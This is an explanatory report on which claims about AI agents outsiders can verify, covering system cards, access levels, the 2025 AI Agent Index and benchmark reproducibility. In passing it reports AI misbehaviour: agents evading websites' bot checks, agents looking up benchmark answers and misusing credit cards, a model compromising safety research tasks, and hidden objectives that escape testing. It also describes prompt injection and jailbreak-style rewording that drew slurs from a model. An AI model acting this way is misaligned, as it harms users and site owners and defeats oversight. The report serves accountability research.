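# Which Claims About AI Agents Outsiders Can Verify

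## What agent documentation claims and what counts as checking it

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human involvement. For example, a user might ask an agent to find a cheaper electricity contract and switch to it, and the agent would open websites, compare tariffs and fill in the forms. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into clicks, file edits or payments, and supplies memory and instructions. Definitions of an agent vary in strictness. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what developers publish about 30 agents, excludes chatbots that only answer questions. To be included, a product must be able to make consequential decisions without continuous user input, pursue a high-level goal by making at least three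 tool calls on its own, change things in its environment, and handle under-specified instructions across a range of tasks.

The company that builds and offers an agent, called the developer here, describes it in several kinds of document. A model card covers a single model's intended uses, measured performance, training data and known limits. A system card covers a whole deployed system, including the safeguards around the model. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, distinguishes the two in this way, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies often mix them. Some companies use other names. Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" serve as system cards, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025). Developers also issue risk reports, which set out what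 serious harm a model could do and how the company limits it, as well as price lists and trust pages that list security practices and certificates.

No common standard sets what these documents must contain, and the same company may disclose different things from one release to the next. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model listed the share of training text from each source. For LLaMA 2, a few months later, Meta disclosed only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". NTIA concluded that such differences make it hard to tell whether a developer is being deliberately vague or does not know the details.

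People still base decisions on this documentation. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, US federal agencies that buy language models must request the acceptable use policy and the model, system or data cards. The memorandum addresses truthfulness and political neutrality, and directs agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe how companies that adopt AI systems use the evaluation section to judge where a person must check the output, and the limitations section to decide what extra controls to add. Insurers and investors bring other questions to the documents. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* explains that the documents carry so much weight because, without rigorous independent validation, they are often one of the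 few sources of information available to outsiders.

### A sample documentation page

Quillon is an invented browser agent whose documentation page makes ten claims of a familiar type. The company that sells it, the model and the benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) are also invented.

| Claim | Subject | Wording on the page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price | $20 a month with 5 million tokens included; further use costs $4 per million tokens. |
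| 2 | Cost per task | A typical task costs about $0.30. |
| 3 | Underlying model | Every task runs on Corvus 4. |
| 4 | Benchmark score | Quillon completes 78% of the tasks in WebErrands. |
| 5 | Web conduct | Quillon identifies itself to websites and obeys robots.txt. |
| 6 | Approval prompts | Quillon always asks before it pays, sends a message or enters a password. |
| 7 | Prompt-injection defence | Quillon blocks 99% of prompt-injection attacks. |
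| 8 | Red-teaming | Independent experts red-teamed Quillon before release, and the company fixed every serious flaw they found. |
| 9 | Monitoring | The company monitors agent activity around the clock. |
| 10 | Compliance | The company holds a SOC 2 Type II certificate. |

Tokens are the fragments of text that companies count to measure a model's use. Robots.txt is a file that lists the pages a website's owner wants automated visitors to leave alone. Claims 6 and 7 describe guardrails, which are technical limits on what an agent can do or will agree to do, such as a permission prompt, a filter or a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Prompt injection is text planted in a web page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a product review might contain a hidden command to forward the user's emails. Red-teaming means looking for a system's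 weaknesses by trying to make it fail or misbehave. Monitoring means recording and reviewing what agents do in use, so that someone notices misbehaviour and stops it. A SOC 2 report gives an outside accountant's opinion on how a service company protects its customers' data.

Quillon's page is more complete than some real ones. Staufer and colleagues found no agent-specific safety evaluation, third-party testing or benchmark results for Comet, the search company Perplexity's browser agent, as of the end of 2025.

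### Published, precise, open to evidence

Whether a developer has published a claim, whether the wording is precise enough to test, and whether an outsider can obtain the evidence are separate matters. Readers easily take a yes to one for a yes to all. (An outsider here is anyone whom the developer neither employs nor controls: a customer, a researcher, a website owner, an evaluator, an auditor, a regulator.)

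It can be hard to tell even whether a claim has been published. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. Of six model cards from one publisher, all based on the same underlying evidence, three state the claim in prose, two only show two scores side by side, and one relies on a table cell. In the last three, the publisher never quite states the claim, so readers have to infer it.

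Claims on such pages are imprecise more often than their confident tone suggests. Claim 9 on the Quillon page doesn't specify what the company records, who looks at it or how soon, so almost no finding could contradict it. Claim 7 gives a figure of 99% but doesn't specify which attacks it covers or after how many tries. Imprecise wording could also lead to a dispute over a result in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026), which tested the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 against the models themselves. One sentence in the Opus card reports on a question-answering test for bias and adds that the model's excess caution there "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The researchers read this as a general claim about the model. They reworded a request for racial slurs that the model had refused, obtained a list of slurs,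 and counted it as a counterexample. Anthropic, the developer, could fairly answer that the sentence only described results on one test. The wording supports both readings, and the list of slurs refutes the claim under the general reading but has no bearing on it under the narrower one.

Claim 3 is very precise, but outsiders cannot check it because the record of which model handled a task is on the company's servers. Moshood and colleagues identified 56 safety claims in the two cards, on self-harm, violence and bias, and judged that 29 of them could be tested by sending the model prompts and reading its answers. An existing public benchmark had prompts relevant to only 17 of those 29. Most of the other claims concerned internal behaviour, or evaluations that outsiders cannot rerun. The classification rests on majority votes among three of the researchers, and it covers models rather than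 agents. The share of testable claims might well be lower for a page like Quillon's, which makes claims about staff and procedures.

### Levels of access

How much an outsider can check depends on what the developer lets them see, and at the lowest level of access they see only documents. A careful reader can compare a page with its earlier versions or with the company's other statements and notice gaps, but even this is laborious. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws on 52 papers and ten interviews, reports that readers cannot reliably compare results across sources or trace a summary claim to its evidence.

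The next way to check a claim is to use the product, which specialists call black-box access. The outsider chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, but nothing in between. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. An auditor can also repeat a query as often as necessary, which is rarely possible with a firm's human recruiters. But there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add that a black-box tester cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. They also say that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

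With partial internal access (grey-box access), evaluators may see some of a model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word or some of its intermediate computations. Full access to model internals (white-box access) includes the weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the ability to train the model further. This access lets evaluators search for harmful abilities that don't appear in ordinary use.

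The remaining level, access to records and staff, is separate from the others rather than a step above them. Brundage and colleagues list what it may include: system logs, monitoring dashboards, approval emails, board minutes, interviews with employees, and walkthroughs in which an auditor follows a procedure from start to finish. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, white-box access on its own does not allow an auditor to evaluate a developer's methods or data. For example, an auditor with all the weights of Quillon's model could not tell from them whether anyone reads the alerts.

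When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it argued against deep access, saying there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this argument unsubstantiated. It has some force for a benchmark score such as claim 4, because running the tasks is more informative than reading the code. But it has none for claims 8 and 9, which are about what people at the company did.

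Time also limits access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

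### Five grades

Putting the claim and the access together gives five grades, from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Grade | Name | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checkable from outside | An outsider with ordinary access to the product or public records can confirm or refute the claim. | The monthly price: subscribe and read the bill. |
| 2 | Refutable from outside | An outsider can prove the claim false with a counterexample but cannot confirm it. | "Always asks before it pays": one payment without a prompt disproves it. |
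| 3 | Checkable with granted access | Only someone whom the developer lets see internal systems, records or staff can check the claim. | "Staff review every alert within an hour": an invited auditor compares the times in the log. |
| 4 | Checkable under legal compulsion | The evidence exists, but outsiders get it only through a court or regulator. | The date on which a company first learned of a breach, when it will not release its emails. |
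| 5 | Self-report only | No outsider now has both the access and the method needed to check the claim. | "The model has no hidden objectives." |

Grades 1 and 2 are easy to confuse because both involve trying the product out. The way Moshood and colleagues report their results shows the difference. They began with 97 harmful requests, of which each model refused more than 95%, and generated 1,836 reworded versions. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model that had refused the original request complied with the reworded one, and human reviewers confirmed 19 of them. Those 19 cases contradicted six of the nine claims that the method could test. For the other three, the researchers wrote "no counterexample observed" and explicitly declined to call them verified. A person therefore has to confirm that a failure is real before it refutes a claim, and a grade 2 claim stays at grade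 2 however many tests find no failure.

Wording also affects the grade. A single counterexample disproves a claim containing "always" or "never", but rarely one containing "typically". Some claims must be split before anyone can grade them. Claim 5, for example, covers both how Quillon identifies itself and which pages it visits.

Grade 5 is a judgement about current methods and could change. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains that testing cannot settle whether a model has a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Methods that read a model's internal computations are more promising. The paper cites experiments in which simple classifiers applied to these computations caught 95–99% of deceptive answers, with a false alarm rate of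 1%. However, catching known deceptions is much easier than showing that none exist, and the classifiers required access to the model's internals that independent checkers generally do not have. Seth and Sankarapu do not consider these methods mature enough to close the gap on their own.

### True claims that nobody can check

A claim that ranks low on this scale may still be true. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if its evidence does not support the inference drawn from it. They stress that a fragile claim may be both true and useful. Quillon's red team may have done what claim 8 describes, but a careless company could publish the same sentence at a fraction of the cost, and a buyer would see no difference. Brundage and colleagues expect this to put responsible developers at a disadvantage.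 They also warn that a sound audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it.

Developers have legitimate reasons to hold some evidence back. Security is the most obvious, because a detailed account of how Quillon detects prompt injection would help people get past it. Even modest disclosures can reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from the word probabilities it returned. Privacy is a particular concern with browser agents, whose logs hold the pages customers visited and the forms they filled in. Governments accept some of this reasoning. OMB, for example, advises federal agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights.

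A company with something to hide can conveniently give the same reasons. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to present their systems favourably and disclose selectively, and suggests third-party audits as one corrective. Confidentiality is a strong reason not to publish a log, but a much weaker reason not to show it to an auditor who has signed a non-disclosure agreement. Other industries control this kind of access with on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and records of every file opened. Charnock and colleagues think AI companies could do the same, though some lack the staff time and experience required. How much such an audit proves depends on how far the auditor still relies on the company's statements. The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues are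 meant to express that degree of reliance.

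## The 2025 AI Agent Index: what developers publish about 30 agents

The 2025 AI Agent Index is the most detailed survey of agent documentation so far. It shows which subjects developers write about and which they leave out, but it offers much less evidence on whether what they write is true.

### How the researchers built it

Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates found by putting research questions to language models. They compared the list with other databases and asked two experts on the Chinese industry about possible blind spots. A product had to meet the definition of an agent and show at least one of three signs of importance: at least 10,000 web searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that had joined certain industry bodies or safety commitments. It also had to be publicly available, work without programming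 skills and serve general purposes. The last rule excluded agents that only write code or analyse legal documents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, qualified because it can carry out general tasks by writing code.

The final list has 12 chat agents (such as ChatGPT Agent), 5 browser agents (such as Comet), and 13 enterprise platforms (such as Microsoft Copilot Studio) on which businesses set up their own agents.

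Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. Each researcher handled certain subjects for all 30 agents, so that one person's standard applied to every company. A second person reviewed each entry, and the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. They also had GPT-5.2 search the web to find errors in the entries, and checked its suggestions by hand. The entries describe the situation on 31 December 2025 and average 14 words.

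On 12 December 2025 the team sent each company its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. By publication, 23% had responded, and only 4 of 30 had made substantive comments. Most entries are therefore the researchers' reading of public documents, and the developers neither confirmed nor disputed them. No 2026 edition has appeared, and the AI Agent Index website still carries the 2025 one.

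### Where the gaps are

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, about one in six. Gaps are much more common in the safety category, where 135 of 240 fields are empty. This category has eight fields per agent, including guardrails, test results and known incidents.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety fields with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
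| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Enterprise vendors tend to treat safety as compliance and data security, and they leave much of the rest to the customer. Seven of the 13 describe guardrails that a customer can set up but no sandbox or other containment. The browser figure is based on only five products, so one well-documented agent could shift it by up to 20 percentage points. It still matters because browser agents work with the least supervision. Comet and the agent from Browser Use, for example, give the user no way to intervene during a task.

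The figure for chat agents is lower partly because seven of the 12 come from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which publish long system cards for their models. But the chat group also includes the two products with the least safety information, Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi, which each have information for only one of the eight fields.

Of the items in the Index, developers publish test results least often. Of the 30 agents, 25 have no published internal safety results, 23 have no information on third-party testing, and nine have no documented guardrails. Developers report capability somewhat more often, with benchmark scores published for nine agents. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent's own behaviour for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

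### "None found" and "None"

In the Index, "None found" means that the researchers found no public information, while "None" means that they confirmed an absence. The nine agents without documented guardrails may therefore still have them. A company may test its product but keep the results private, share them only with customers, or publish them in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two that the researchers covered. Only one of the five agents from Chinese-incorporated companies has a published safety framework, but Staufer and colleagues caution that the others may have frameworks that are not publicly documented.

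In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) did not make this distinction. They covered 67 systems with 33 fields each and wrote "None" or "Unknown" wherever they had no information. They found a safety policy for 13 systems, internal safety evaluations for five and external ones for six. The two editions cannot be compared to find a trend, because the second has stricter entry rules and kept only nine of the earlier fields unchanged.

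*Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a University of Cambridge press article on the Index by people close to the project, says developers are "withholding evidence of the safety practices" behind their agents. The headline is accurate, but "withholding" implies that the evidence exists. For any one agent, the Index doesn't establish whether the developer ran tests without disclosing them or ran none.

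A filled field usually means that the developer has made a statement on the subject. The researchers opened accounts and explored the interfaces where they could, but they ran no experiments on how the agents behave, such as sending an agent to a website to see how it identified itself. Seven of the products have open-source frameworks, but for open-source agents the researchers relied on the documentation and did not analyse the code. There are exceptions, such as the entry on Claude Code's web conduct, which includes both Anthropic's promise to obey robots.txt and website operators' reports of very heavy crawling, some of which appeared to ignore the operators' preferences.

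### HubSpot Breeze and Claude Code

HubSpot sells software for managing customer relations. Its Breeze Agents are templates that a business fills in to create agents, such as one that answers customers' questions. Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot protects the models with a layer called PurpleLlama and that a security firm, Packetlabs, carried out a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers found no published method or results, so readers can't tell what the testers tried, whether they attacked the agents themselves, or what they got past.

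More evidence exists than the Index could record. HubSpot's *Trust Center*, a website for customers' security reviews, offers a summary of a 2025 penetration test that covered the company's web application, "including the LLMs that power HubSpot's AI features". According to HubSpot, the summary gives the scope, methods, key findings and fixes. Customers can open restricted documents on the site after confirming an email address, while anyone else must first accept a non-disclosure agreement. If the summary is restricted, the Index could not have used it, because it draws on public information. Someone who reads the summary can judge how relevant the test was but cannot repeat it.

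HubSpot's public documents do not supply the missing test results, although HubSpot promises "AI you can understand and verify" on its AI page. Its card for *Breeze Agents* describes 14 agents and lists the same three security frameworks under each one, but gives no test results. Naming a framework shows which list of risks the company considered, but not how the agent performed against it. Packetlabs has published a case study of its work for HubSpot, which lists protecting customer data and controlling staff access as the main aims and reports no results for agents.

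The security vendor Adversa AI reports secondhand, in its profile *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, that Packetlabs found low overall risk but that prompt injection was not fully fixed. The profile cites the Index and HubSpot's own pages, but no test report. The finding may well be right, but a buyer cannot trace it to the people who did the testing.

HubSpot is not unusually secretive about this. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* for its AI sales agent, updated in August 2026, covers only the tests and their scope, and states that it contains no details of vulnerabilities or findings. Security is a weaker reason for withholding the number and severity of the flaws, or details of those already repaired.

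Outsiders can more easily examine how well such an agent does its job. In *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent*, the software review site G2 tested HubSpot's customer-service agent on 50 standard tasks in each of four runs. The agent passed an average of 18.5 tasks per run. This result provides little information about security, but it came from G2 rather than HubSpot.

Claude Code is the only product with information in all eight safety fields. Its entry describes permission prompts, filters that scan for prompt injection, a sandbox, evaluations, outside red-teaming and a bug bounty (a reward for people who report flaws). A full set of entries measures disclosure, not safety. One of the eight fields is for known incidents, and Claude Code's lists a cyber-espionage campaign.

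Four of the eight fields also cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model on which Claude Code can run. Under the researchers' guide, tests of a model alone do not count as tests of the agent unless the developer puts them in the proper context. The researchers evidently accepted this card because it has a section on misuse of agents. That decision is borderline, and the paper is not consistent about it. In one place it lists four products, including Claude Code, as having a system card specific to the agent, but in another it lists only two, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code's entry also appears to show third-party testing, yet the paper omits it from its list of three agents with documented third-party testing.

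Still, anyone can read in Anthropic's card which attacks the testers used and object that they were too few or aimed at the wrong thing. HubSpot's public statements about Breeze contain no details that a critic could assess.

### From "stated" to "verified"

Staufer and colleagues print the full entry for Claude Code, which has at least one checkable statement in each of the Index's six categories. The table uses the grades introduced earlier, from 1 (checkable from outside) to 5 (self-report only).

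| Category | Stated for Claude Code at the end of 2025 | What an outsider would need | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product overview | The Pro plan costs $20 a month. | A subscription and the bill | 1 |
| Company and accountability | The developer is Anthropic, PBC, incorporated in Delaware. | The state's company register | 1 |
| Company and accountability | Anthropic has a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. | The published text to show that it exists; internal records and interviews to show that staff follow it | 1 for existence, 3 for practice |
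| Technical capabilities | The user chooses which Claude model runs. | The company's server records for the task | 3 |
| Autonomy and control | The agent asks permission before it runs commands or edits files. | Many varied tasks under the default settings, watching for one unapproved action | 2 |
| Autonomy and control | The user can stop the agent at any time. | Attempts to stop it at many different moments | 2 |
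| Ecosystem interaction | Anthropic's web bots obey robots.txt. | A website's visitor logs, and proof of whose bot made each visit | 2 |
| Safety, evaluation and impact | The agent can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. | Repeated attempts to make it write elsewhere | 2 |
| Safety, evaluation and impact | Outsiders red-teamed the model's use of tools. | The testers' full report, the attacks they used, the version they tested, and their freedom to discuss it | 3 |

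The Index could easily include some of these checks, because reading a bill or looking up a company takes minutes. Testing whether a permission prompt ever fails could take weeks for a single agent. A survey of documents was a reasonable way to cover 30 products, but it leaves the most useful testing undone.

Customers build part of the product on enterprise platforms, which makes verification harder in a way that Claude Code mostly avoids. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can run without it. A tester who finds that approval works in one company's set-up learns little about another's. HubSpot cannot foresee every set-up, and its customers cannot inspect the underlying model, so verifying a safety claim about a deployed Breeze agent would require both to cooperate.

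Even the technical fields can be hard to confirm for such a product. The 2025 AI Agent Index recorded that Breeze supported only OpenAI's models, but Adversa AI also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. HubSpot may have added it after data collection for the Index ended.

Outsiders can sometimes learn what agents do on the open web without the developer's help. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a series from a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, reconstructs agents' activity from the traces they leave in public. In October 2026 a volunteer contributor described agents running on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models that tried to get past websites' bot checks during benchmark runs, though the post did not establish that any attempt succeeded. Another post that day described what might be agents searching historical newspapers, but the model and operator could not be identified. Such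 traces can reveal a pattern of behaviour, but they cannot refute a particular company's claim until someone links them to that company's agent. Developers publish stable identifying details that would help make that link for only 7 of the 30 indexed agents.

Outsiders usually cannot verify internal safety results, because the developers of 25 of the 30 agents publish no figures that an auditor could compare with company records.

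### A comparison with model developers

The companies that build the underlying models also publish less than the leading examples show is possible. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, each measuring whether a company discloses a particular piece of information in enough detail. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

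The fall probably overstates how much companies changed. The researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

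Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into reporting. The seven companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than the six whose information the researchers had to gather themselves. Anthropic did not submit a report and finished in a middle group that averaged 36, although its coding agent has the fullest safety entry in the AI Agent Index. The two projects measure different things. Wan and colleagues give much of their weight to training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release, the subjects on which companies disclose least.

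Both projects score disclosure, so a false but detailed statement could earn as much credit as a true one. Wan and colleagues do ask whether outsiders could check the evaluations, and the companies do poorly on this. They publish many test results, but often with too little detail for anyone else to reproduce them, and only some let third parties test a model before release. None of the 13 companies adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests, so readers cannot tell whether a model scored well because of its ability or because it had already seen the questions.

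## Benchmark results: can a reader reproduce what a system card reports?

Readers seldom have everything they need to reproduce a benchmark score, even though it should be one of the easier claims to check. The tasks are often public, and anyone with access to the product can in principle run them again. Two audits presented at workshops of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, give an idea of how often necessary information is missing.

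### Two audits of published claims

Chaudhury asked whether outsiders can validate developers' claims using only the information released alongside them. The audit rated 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers on six fields that together measure reproducibility. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the test was incompletely described, or outsiders had no access to the developer's test conditions. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and with only 61 claims, the percentage is rough. Rating five claims differently could change it by eight points.

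Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* was broader and used a simpler scale. It rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). They came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and 24 reports from HELM, a public suite of language model tests. On a three-point "OECD-aligned" scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and about 42% fell in between. Safety claims had weaker support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

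The two headline figures are compatible because Chaudhury's rubric measures whether an outsider could repeat the test, while Mahule's measures how much support the claim has. A developer may publish plenty of supporting figures for a claim but keep the test questions private, which makes the test impossible for outsiders to repeat.

Neither figure is an error rate. Even if Quillon did score 78% on WebErrands, claim 4 would fail Chaudhury's rubric because nobody could repeat the test from what the page discloses.

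Mahule's lower figure for safety claims fits a pattern that Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues call "evidential inversion" in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026). In this pattern, the more that depends on a claim, the harder it tends to be to reproduce. The researchers rate the reproducibility of ordinary capability benchmarks as moderate, because developers often release the questions. They rate safety test results as low, because developers usually publish only a summary figure, and overall conclusions about systemic risk as near zero. These ratings are the researchers' own judgement in a position paper.

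### Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Even a very detailed system card can leave readers unable to repeat its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, runs to more than 300 pages. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block requests in areas such as hacking and biology. It offered Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, only to a small number of partners.

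*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, without testing the models themselves. It concludes that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because these relied on internal testing software, proprietary evaluation methods, large computing budgets or configurations that Anthropic does not offer through its public interface. Some of these obstacles are much easier to remove than others. Anthropic could publish its testing software without giving anyone the model, and a wealthy tester could match a large budget, but outsiders cannot use a configuration unless Anthropic offers it.

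Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It credits Anthropic with fuller comparisons with competitors and more information on contamination, the overlap between test questions and training data. But it criticises the company for no longer disclosing some details about contaminated data.

Anyone can check some of Simula's other criticisms by comparing published passages, without access to the model. The card includes a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic's executive summary describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Simula's researchers consider such regressions, reported quietly under a reassuring headline, the clearest sign that Anthropic made the model look better than the evidence warranted.

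Shortly after the release, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to shut both models down for all users. While they were offline, outsiders could not rerun even the fully documented tests.

### One score, seven settings

Toolathlon is a benchmark of 108 office, online shopping, data analysis and web research tasks. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 61.7%. A tester would have to match at least seven settings to reproduce that figure. Where the system card doesn't report how a setting affects the Toolathlon score, the table uses its effect on another test from the same card.

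| Setting | For the 61.7% score | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 also scores 61.7%, but it solves 55.6% of tasks on all three tries, against 58.3% for Mythos 5. |
| Scaffold | Anthropic's internal one | A scaffold equivalent to the published one would score about 3 points lower. |
| Tools | 604 tools in 32 applications | On ScreenSpot-Pro, which involves finding small items in screenshots, tools raise Mythos 5 from 87.3% to 90.7%. |
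| Compute budget | "Max" effort | On Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending machine business, Fable 5 did best at "high" effort, one of the settings below the maximum. |
| Number of tries | Average of three | 66.7% if one success in three is enough; 58.3% if all three must succeed |
| Task set | All 108 tasks, roughly a quarter of them impossible as published | About 82% without the impossible tasks |
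| Grader | Programs that check the resulting files and side effects | On the Legal Agent Benchmark, Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the individual criteria but met every criterion in only 16.9% of tasks. |

Which model wins can depend on how many of its tries must succeed. If one success in three tries is enough, Opus 4.8 beats Mythos 5 by 67.6% to 66.7%, a difference of one task. But if all three must succeed, Mythos 5 wins by 58.3% to 48.1%. The stricter count is more relevant to a business that wants an agent to process invoices unattended, but a developer could truthfully advertise either result. Tools can also reverse a ranking. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Mythos 5 beats the earlier Claude Mythos Preview by eight points without tools and loses by about two with them.

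Another setting is whether the agent receives documents as text or as images. In OfficeQA Pro, the agent has to find and calculate figures from old US Treasury bulletins. Anthropic gave its models text extracted from the bulletins, and Mythos 5 scored 67.1% to Opus 4.8's 66.2%. Databricks, which created the benchmark, had the models read the pages as images and measured 57.9% for Fable 5 and 48.1% for Opus 4.8. The new model's lead was about one point with extracted text and almost ten with images.

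Anthropic discloses enough for readers to make these comparisons and to catch mistakes. In the text on Toolathlon, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's rate of success on all three tries is more than 5 points above the best previous Claude result, but the table beside it lists 55.6% for Mythos Preview, only 2.7 points below Mythos 5. Anthropic also writes that Mythos 5 needs fewer turns than its predecessors, but two of the earlier models in the table needed fewer than Mythos 5.

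Other mistakes are visible only to the company. On 25 June, 16 days after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of how it had graded the BenchCAD test. The original description included a change that Anthropic had not yet made when it produced the scores, so anyone who followed it would have used the wrong grading method.

The Mythos 5 score on Toolathlon is a grade 3 claim (checkable with granted access), because the scaffold is internal and only Anthropic's partners can use the model. The Fable 5 score comes closer to grade 1 (checkable from outside), because when the model is available, a tester can run the published tasks and expect a result about 3 points lower. Claim 4 on the Quillon page names the benchmark but none of the test settings, so a tester who measured 71% instead of 78% could not tell whether the company had exaggerated or allowed more tries.

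### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

A dispute from 2024 and 2025 involved several of these settings at once. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems created by the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 could solve more than 25% of them. The next-best model had solved 2%, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published its own test results (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*), and Dataconomy put the released model's score at around 10%.

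OpenAI may well have measured the 25% it reported in December, despite Epoch AI's lower score. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said at the time that the figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did far more computation per problem. The released version was tuned for chat and used less computing power, and Epoch AI tested it on an updated set of problems. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, but readers who remembered only the 25% overestimated the product they could buy.

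Outsiders also had reason to doubt the benchmark's independence. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and that it could see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known this. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the material. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept to it.

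Epoch AI's remedy was to prepare 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This made Epoch AI's own tests more trustworthy, but others still couldn't repeat them, because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems. Secret test questions make it harder for a developer to train on the answers, but they also leave everyone else dependent on whoever holds the questions.

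### Who reruns agent benchmarks, and at what cost

The largest public effort to rerun agent benchmarks is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. By October 2026, the data had grown to 29,923 runs, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds (*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, 2026). Only nine of those models appear on every benchmark, and many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing because the tests are expensive. Most scaffolds are also specific to one benchmark, so HAL's results are better evidence about the underlying models than about commercial agents such as Comet or HubSpot's Breeze.

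HAL is more useful than a bare ranking because it publishes its logs as well as its scores. Kapoor and Stroebl used language models to search the logs and found behavior that the scores alone would not have revealed: some agents looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and some misused credit cards when booking flights.

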